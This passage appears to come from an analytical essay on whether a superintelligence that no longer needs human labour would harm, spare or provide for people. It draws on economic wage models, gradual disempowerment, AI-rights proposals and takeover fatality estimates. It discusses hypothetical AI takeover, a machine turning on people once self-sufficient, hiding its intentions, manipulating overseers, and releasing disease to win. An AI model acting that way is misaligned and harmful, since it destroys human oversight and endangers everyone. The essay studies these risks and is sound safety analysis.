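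The price of a report can't rise above 1 part, because the owner would then have the AI write the reports. So the person can earn at most 5 parts an hour. If the land and energy that keep a person alive cost 8 parts for each hour of work, the person can't live on those earnings, even though the trade benefits both sides.

Bostrom writes in a note to chapter 11 that there might always be some wage at which hiring a person is profitable, perhaps 1 cent an hour, but that people with no other income would die out at that wage. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) reports that when he argued that AI would not make human labour worthless, readers objected that horses must have had a comparative advantage in something too, and it didn't save them. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, "no iron law of economics" ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular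 level.

The person's wage also depends on what else the AI could be doing. The table assumes that the AI keeps making some of both goods, so its trade-off between them sets the price.

| What an AI makes in an hour | Highest price of a report | Most a person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 parts or 100 reports | 1 part | 5 parts |
| 1,000 parts or 1,000 reports | 1 part | 5 parts |
| 1,000 parts or 100 reports | 10 parts | 50 parts |
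| 100 parts or 1,000 reports | 0.1 parts | 1 part, by making it |

If an AI improves equally at everything, the most a person can earn stays the same. If it improves only at making parts, its time becomes too valuable to spend on reports, and the person can earn ten times as much. If it improves only at writing reports, the person is better off giving them up.

### Whether chips or energy run short

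The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, bases the most hopeful version of the argument on a shortage of computing power. He imagines that an hour of AI time is worth $1,000 if the AI works as a doctor and $2,000 if it works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in that hour, but it still makes sense to hire her because the AI's time is worth more in engineering. Smith thinks that if AI made society extremely rich, people might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment with her.

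This works because people don't need chips to think. As long as chips are the scarce resource, AI systems can't expand by taking something people need to live. Smith's reason to expect chips to stay scarce is that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

Energy is different because people and machines both need it. Suppose, in the earlier example of parts and reports, that energy is all that limits the number of AIs. Each AI uses 100 units an hour, so each unit yields one part and trades for one part. A person who needs 8 units has to give 8 parts for them. With that energy, an AI could write 8 reports, but the person writes only 5. If the AI becomes ten times better at both jobs, each unit yields 10 parts, so the person has to give 80 parts for the same energy and can still earn at most 5.

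The same improvement in AI that makes people rich when chips are scarce could leave them unable to live on their wages when energy is scarce, because the machines' owners would outbid households for electricity and farmland. This could happen even if no machine seized the grid.

Smith accepts this. When he reposted his article two years later, he said the real economic danger was that AI would take up too much land and energy, and he recommended laws to limit how much data centres could use. Data centres still use far too little of the world's electricity to starve anyone. But the superintelligence in Bostrom's second premise can always use more energy, so it would keep bidding for it as long as its owners or goals allowed.

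Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a similar conclusion from a standard model of the economy. Output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a × A × K^b ÷ L^(1−a)

If a is 0.7 and b is 0.3, the wage halves when AI multiplies the workforce by ten and nothing else changes. The wage recovers if capital also grows tenfold or if technology doubles output. AI could help with both, so Barnett thinks wages might well rise for many years after machines can do every job.

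Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because investment can't increase some things that production needs, such as land. If land has a share of 0.1, a is reduced to 0.6, and labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37 per cent, and technology would have to improve by more than half to offset the fall. Technology can't improve forever either. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

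Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He doesn't derive those odds from the equations, and they also depend on when the necessary AI arrives. He stresses that he isn't forecasting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

### Customers who want a person

Some customers may want a person even when a machine does the job equally well. Bostrom suggests this could apply to athletes, artists, lovers and leaders, and notes that people already pay extra for handmade goods. An audience might care whether a musician actually hears the music. If customers would pay 2 parts for a report because a person wrote it, the writer in the example could earn 10 parts an hour, enough to cover living costs of 8.

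Demand for human service could support a lot of people. If the economy grew a hundredfold and its owners spent 1 per cent of their income on human service, that spending would equal everything the world produces today. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the discussion guide *Superintelligence 17*, expects something like this. He thinks a doctor's work may come to resemble that of a friend or motivational coach, and that wealthy people will employ what amount to personal servants, who will earn a fair amount.

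People would be better off as well-paid servants than as former doctors who are starving, but their jobs would depend on the tastes of whoever has the money. Bostrom points out that engineers might design machines with the same inner experiences as a human performer, and that customers might come to prefer a sufficiently superior machine anyway. Demand for recreational riding has similarly kept millions of horses alive, but it needs fewer of them than farming and transport did, and their number depends on how much people choose to spend.

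### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Pensions and limits on data centres both require governments that act for people who have stopped earning. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments might gradually stop doing so, without any sudden takeover. States, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Institutions lose this second reason, which never had to be written into law, as AI replaces those people.

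Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that got nearly all its revenue from a few AI companies would have a strong reason to keep those companies happy. The companies could use their money to influence laws, and AI-generated media could influence what voters wanted. Each change would make the next one easier. This could happen even if the AI systems didn't seek power, because officials and managers could bring it about by choosing whatever worked best at the time.

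The argument is persuasive about incentives but less so about outcomes. Norway has large oil revenues and still looks after its citizens, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Many governments also treat retired people well, who do little paid work. But retired people can vote, and their countries still depend on their children's labour, so this doesn't show how a government would treat a whole population whose work it didn't need.

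Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. People would notice what was happening and fight back, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks displaced professionals may be better at organising than earlier workers were, and he expects countries to take different paths, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does. He therefore thinks a single worldwide loss of human power is unlikely.

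He is right that Kulveit and colleagues portray people as too passive. But a strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and the argument is about what happens when no employer needs workers. Jedlička concedes that revolts like the Luddites' generally have a short-lived direct impact, and the Luddites revolted when the economy still couldn't run without workers. Differences between countries would help only if the countries that protected people could compete with those that didn't. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while people can still use their labour to bargain for things that would outlast its value, such as a share in the ownership of AI companies or a legal claim on energy and land. Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this and still worry that most people won't see the need to resist until they have little left to bargain with.

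### Why today's wages can't settle it

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. His warning seemed plausible when US unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982. Unemployment has generally stayed far below that level since then, and median real wages have not fallen, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*. Noah Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation.

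This counts against those who have been predicting mass unemployment for decades. But the figures come from an economy in which machines could do some jobs and people were needed for the others, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns machines that can do virtually all jobs. In some economic models, people remain scarce and valuable as long as production needs them for anything important, so wages stay high until automation is nearly complete and then fall sharply. Rising wages today are as consistent with these models as with Cowen's prediction.

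A rise in unemployment wouldn't prove Bostrom right. It could come from a recession, or from workers taking a few years to move into new jobs. Employers may also blame AI for redundancies that had other causes.

The horse figures show how misleading a good trend can be. In 1900, after seventy years of railway building, Americans still had 21.5 million horses and mules. By 1910 they had 24 million, farms, cities and armies all relied on them, and the number kept rising for another five years.

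## Judging whether people who are not needed would be harmed

A farmer who bought a tractor in the 1920s no longer needed his horse, but that alone was not a reason to kill it. He might have it slaughtered because it ate hay, took up pasture that could grow crops, and was worth money to a meatpacker. A farmer who had land to spare and was fond of the horse could let it graze until it died of old age.

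A superintelligence that no longer needed people would be in a similar position. Let h be what people's work is worth to it, r what it would gain by taking the resources they use, and t the losses it would avoid by removing them as a threat. Let c be everything that harming them would cost it, including any concern it has for their welfare. Harming people serves its goals when

r + t > h + c

When people become unnecessary, h falls towards zero and the other terms stay the same, so r and t together must still outweigh c.

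### People as threats and as resources

Bostrom gives two reasons why a superintelligence might harm people it doesn't need in a footnote to his 2012 paper: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He doesn't estimate how large the threat or the resources would be.

The resources that matter most are land, sunlight and metals, and people's bodies hardly count. Bostrom's comparison with the great apes fits well for a machine that builds over people's habitat, as in his takeover scenario. Companies that clear forest in Borneo for oil palms want nothing from the orangutans there. Some orangutans starve when the trees go, and farmers have shot others for raiding crops, so both of Bostrom's reasons apply. But orangutans still exist, partly because some people pay to protect them.

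Agar makes the same point about indifference with the example of ants on a kitchen bench, which people spray without hating them. Most species disappear without anyone aiming to exterminate them. Agar overlooks this when he objects that AI research is unlikely to produce a superintelligence with the goal of exterminating people. A machine could cover farmland with solar panels without having any goal concerning people, just as a builder can pour concrete over an ants' nest without thinking about the ants.

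People might threaten a superintelligence in ways other than reaching its off switch. Soares (2023) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman disagreed in the discussion below the post, estimating that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

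Shulman assumes much better computers than today's. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while a current AI chip can draw two kilowatts with its cooling. But running one such chip for each of eight billion people would take only 16 terawatts, about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that could collect energy on that scale could spare the energy for the guards.

The machine's motive to harm people because they threaten it is strongest while it is weak, when they might still defeat it and it has few resources for guarding them. Its motive to harm them for their resources grows later, as it builds more.

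### Cooperation that lasts while it pays

Bostrom accepts that people might arrange things so that a machine calculating digits of pi can calculate the most digits by promoting human welfare. But if it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". He concludes that it is dangerous to rely on a machine's instrumental reasons to keep it safe.

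Bostrom's 2012 argument doesn't require deception, unlike the treacherous turn in his later book, in which a machine hides its intentions. Suppose h is 10, c is 2, r is 3 and t is 1. The machine would lose 12 and gain 4 by harming people, so it cooperates and can honestly say that it intends to. If robots then take over most of the work and h falls to 1, it would lose 3 and still gain 4 by harming people, even though its final goal hasn't changed.

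A machine that cares much more about people, with a c of 20, would also treat them well while h is 10, so someone who had watched both machines for ten years could not tell them apart. Self-sufficiency is therefore a possible turning point, and good behaviour before it is weak evidence of how a machine will behave afterwards.

Researchers could still learn something from smaller tests. They could let an agent promise another team some of its computing time in return for data, then check whether it kept the promise once it had the data. Breaking the promise would show early that the agent had a low c, but an agent that kept it might either care about promises or only want to stay on good terms with people it still needed.

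### The price of sparing people

The most common reason for hope is that sparing people would cost a superintelligence almost nothing. The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that falls on it is

(6,371 ÷ 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy.

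Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that having to give up very little is no reason to give it up. His example was Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, but he won't send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. Arnault does give to charity, but to causes he has chosen. In the comparison above, even a tiny r is enough if h, t and c are all zero.

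The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that c would be zero. In his comments on Soares's post, he guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth liveable would mainly delay the AI, perhaps by a month. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. Christiano expects the preferences of trained machines to be messy too, so he thinks it quite plausible that they would care slightly about the civilisation that built them. He admits that a slight dislike would matter just as much.

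Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubts that the people alive now would benefit. Humans trying to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and could change the animals a great deal to do it. An AI that preserved people in the same spirit could end up with a facsimile of them that suited its own tastes.

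A machine that cares slightly about people would also not necessarily give up a slight share of its resources for them. Suppose a machine wants paperclips but values each human life as much as a million tonnes of them. Eight billion lives are then worth 8 × 10¹⁵ tonnes. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, around 750,000 times as much, so the machine would take the planet apart if it could use all of it. It would move people elsewhere first if that meant giving up less than a million tonnes of paperclips per person.

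Keeping people alive would take far fewer resources than keeping the Earth as it is. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the planet, though growing their food would take considerably more. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) describes a machine that boils the oceans while people survive in a shelter. Running copies of their brains on computers might take even fewer resources. So even if a machine spared people, it might not leave them their homes.

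Because keeping people alive would use so few resources, a self-sufficient machine also has a reason to wait. Suppose killing everyone would increase its future resources by a billionth, but there is some chance that its factories would later fail without a skill only people had, and it would lose everything. The killing is worthwhile only if that chance is below about one in a billion. A machine that had just passed Cotra's threshold for self-sufficiency could hardly be that sure. It might keep people alive for a long time as insurance, although a few thousand engineers would be enough.

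A superintelligence could act against people much sooner if it saw them as a threat. If people had a one in a thousand chance of destroying it, it would do better to kill them as soon as its risk of failing without them fell below one in a thousand.

Rivalry between AIs could also increase what they lose by sparing people. Christiano thinks conflict among powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A lone superintelligence would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but an AI in a race might lose much of what it could have gained by starting a few days late. Competition between AIs may therefore help protect people from a takeover but make them less likely to survive if one happens.

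Redwood Research adds two mundane reasons why a superintelligence's slight concern for people might not protect them. The machine might be so impatient that a month's delay matters to it, or it might never act on such a minor wish, just as plenty of people would give a penny to save a rare beetle but hardly any have done so.

### Fear of someone more powerful

A superintelligence with no rival on Earth might worry about one elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilisations that span galaxies, a god, or, if people live in a simulation, whoever is running it. Bostrom thinks the universe may well be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many very advanced civilisations.

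Such beings might have norms, and a new superintelligence might have reasons to follow them. Bostrom expects it to comply when that serves its interests, for example because these beings could reward or punish it. If its only reasons were moral, it might not comply unless it already cared about morality.

Sparing people would use so little of a machine's resources that even a small chance of punishment could be reason enough to do it. If killing everyone gains the machine a billionth of its resources, but carries a one in a million chance that the host will take away 1 per cent of them, the expected loss is ten times the gain. This reason could still hold once the machine is self-sufficient, because it doesn't depend on people's work or strength.

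The host's influence would protect people only if the host wanted them protected, and Bostrom doesn't show that it would. He warns that an exclusive focus on human welfare may be objectionable. He also considers a host made up mostly of machines whose designers failed to give them the intended goals. If such failures usually led to the same goal, that host might prefer people to fail too, because their new machine would then share the host's goal. The prospect of punishment would give a machine no reason to kill people or to spare them if it thought the host equally likely to punish either.

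*What can we say about the cosmic host?* objects that the idea rests on assumptions about the motives of advanced AIs and aliens that need much better grounding. Bostrom notes that some self-interested reasons for following norms depend on not knowing certain things, and a superintelligence might not stay uncertain. It could, for example, search the nearby galaxies and find nobody. It might never be able to rule out that it lived in a simulation, but guesses about an unknown simulator are not something people can safely rely on.

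### Trade and legal rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose protecting people by allowing advanced AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies can. At present an AI's owner can delete it or change its goals whenever it proves less useful than a replacement. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to stop it before it does.

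Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their model, a side that attacks while the other does nothing gets a payoff of 5,000, and the victim gets zero. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

A contract not to exterminate humanity would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it, but ordinary contracts might. For example, people could sell an AI computing time in return for a cancer treatment, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than it could have got by attacking, and can go on earning.

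Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, the whole endless series is worth

3 ÷ (1 − d)

This reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994. With one trade a day, the machine could discount the future by at most about 20 per cent a year. With one trade a month, the limit would be about 0.7 per cent a year. More frequent or more valuable trades would make peace easier to keep.

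Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their final game, even when both sides would gain more from trade, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. They cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful, including an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence comes from groups that could not manufacture replacements for each other.

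In the model, attacking ends all future trade, so the attacker loses a lot. A self-sufficient AI might avoid that loss. If it had robots that did the same work as people, it would keep benefiting from that work after an attack. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart and rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that doesn't need to be paid.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if human labour loses all its value to AI. They hope that comparative advantage will prevent this, and it might as long as the AI is limited by chips. If it is limited by energy, they expect it to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark". This outcome is very close to the popular summary of Bostrom, but they reach it from economics, and only for an AI that is short of energy.

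Salib and Goldstein would refuse AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because any of these could upset the balance of strength. A self-sufficient AI population can by definition keep making copies without people, so it would already have one of the abilities they want the law to restrain.

Before an AI becomes self-sufficient, trade could give it a reason to wait and give people a chance to learn more about its goals. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might prolong the protection trade offers by arranging for valuable resources to self-destruct after a takeover. The AI would then gain less from an attack, unless it disarmed the arrangement first. Once an AI is self-sufficient and no court or army can oppose it, the law protects people only if the AI still gains from their work or values keeping its agreements.

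### Values acquired in training

A machine whose final goals include keeping people alive has a reason to spare them even if they are neither useful nor dangerous. Self-sufficiency would not remove that reason, and the machine would usually try to preserve this goal along with its other final goals. Of all the reasons for restraint, this one best fits an AI that is self-sufficient and unopposed.

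It is much less clear that training will produce such a machine. A reader of Redwood Research's notes gave only a 1 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would spare people because of preferences from its training. The reader argued that developers would have to get many things right to instil real concern for people, and that if they had, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a fair reason not to assume that a machine which seizes control has otherwise turned out well.

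But a machine can care a great deal about people's lives and have little respect for their control, like Clark's benevolent machine, which manipulates its overseers for everyone's good. People often treat other species in a similar way, taking their land and then setting some of it aside as a nature reserve. Training could easily teach a machine not to hurt people in thousands of ordinary situations without teaching it to hand back power that it could keep.

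In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange motives might still refuse chances to take power. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on this with AIs smarter than people. If developers have to rely on it with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a different approach.

Bostrom suggested that an AI could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal. If it did so while it still needed people, it would have a reason to keep its promises once it no longer needed them. But people would have to verify that it had adopted this goal, and researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably enough to tell whether it has the goal or only claims to because the claim is useful.

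### Extinction, survival and being provided for

People who ask whether a superintelligence would "spare humanity" may have very different outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What happens to people | What would bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | The machine has no concern for people, or sparing them costs more than its concern is worth |
| Survival without control | Some or all live on, perhaps in shelters, and decide nothing important | The machine has a little concern for people, or somebody pays it to keep them |
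| Being provided for | People live well on a share of the machine's wealth | The machine cares about what people themselves want |

Redwood Research estimates that if AIs with goals their developers never intended took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent, and about half of all people would die on average. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk. The takeover itself adds about 4 or 5 points, as does the possibility that the AIs have the goal of killing people or changing them beyond recognition.

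These estimates are rough guesses, and the result depends heavily on how likely the AIs are to have any motive to keep people alive. Redwood Research gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives a chance of nearly 70 per cent that a small motive exists and is enough. The reader who doubted that training would help put the chance of any such motive at 10 to 15 per cent, and most of that came from the possibility that aliens might want people alive. Using 12 per cent instead of 85 lowers the result to about 10 per cent.

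The estimate also includes deaths during the takeover. An AI willing to devote only a billionth of its resources to keeping people alive might still release a disease or threaten cities if it was unsure of winning and this improved its chances by a few per cent. Only a strong concern for people would stop it. Someone convinced by Christiano's argument that sparing people would take few resources should therefore still expect a takeover to be very dangerous, especially if the AI was not much stronger than its opponents.

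People could survive without control in very different conditions. A few thousand might live in a sealed shelter, or eight billion might keep their cities but lose the power to change how they were governed. Bostrom's six premises don't show which of these is more likely, because they concern what the machine could do without and include little about what it would want to keep.

Providing for people would require much more of a superintelligence than sparing them. It would have to care about what people want for themselves, and keep caring as their wants changed. If it got this slightly wrong, people could not correct it by voting, striking or switching it off. A society that automated its industry but kept control of its machines could also provide for everyone, and its citizens could still complain about how it did so.
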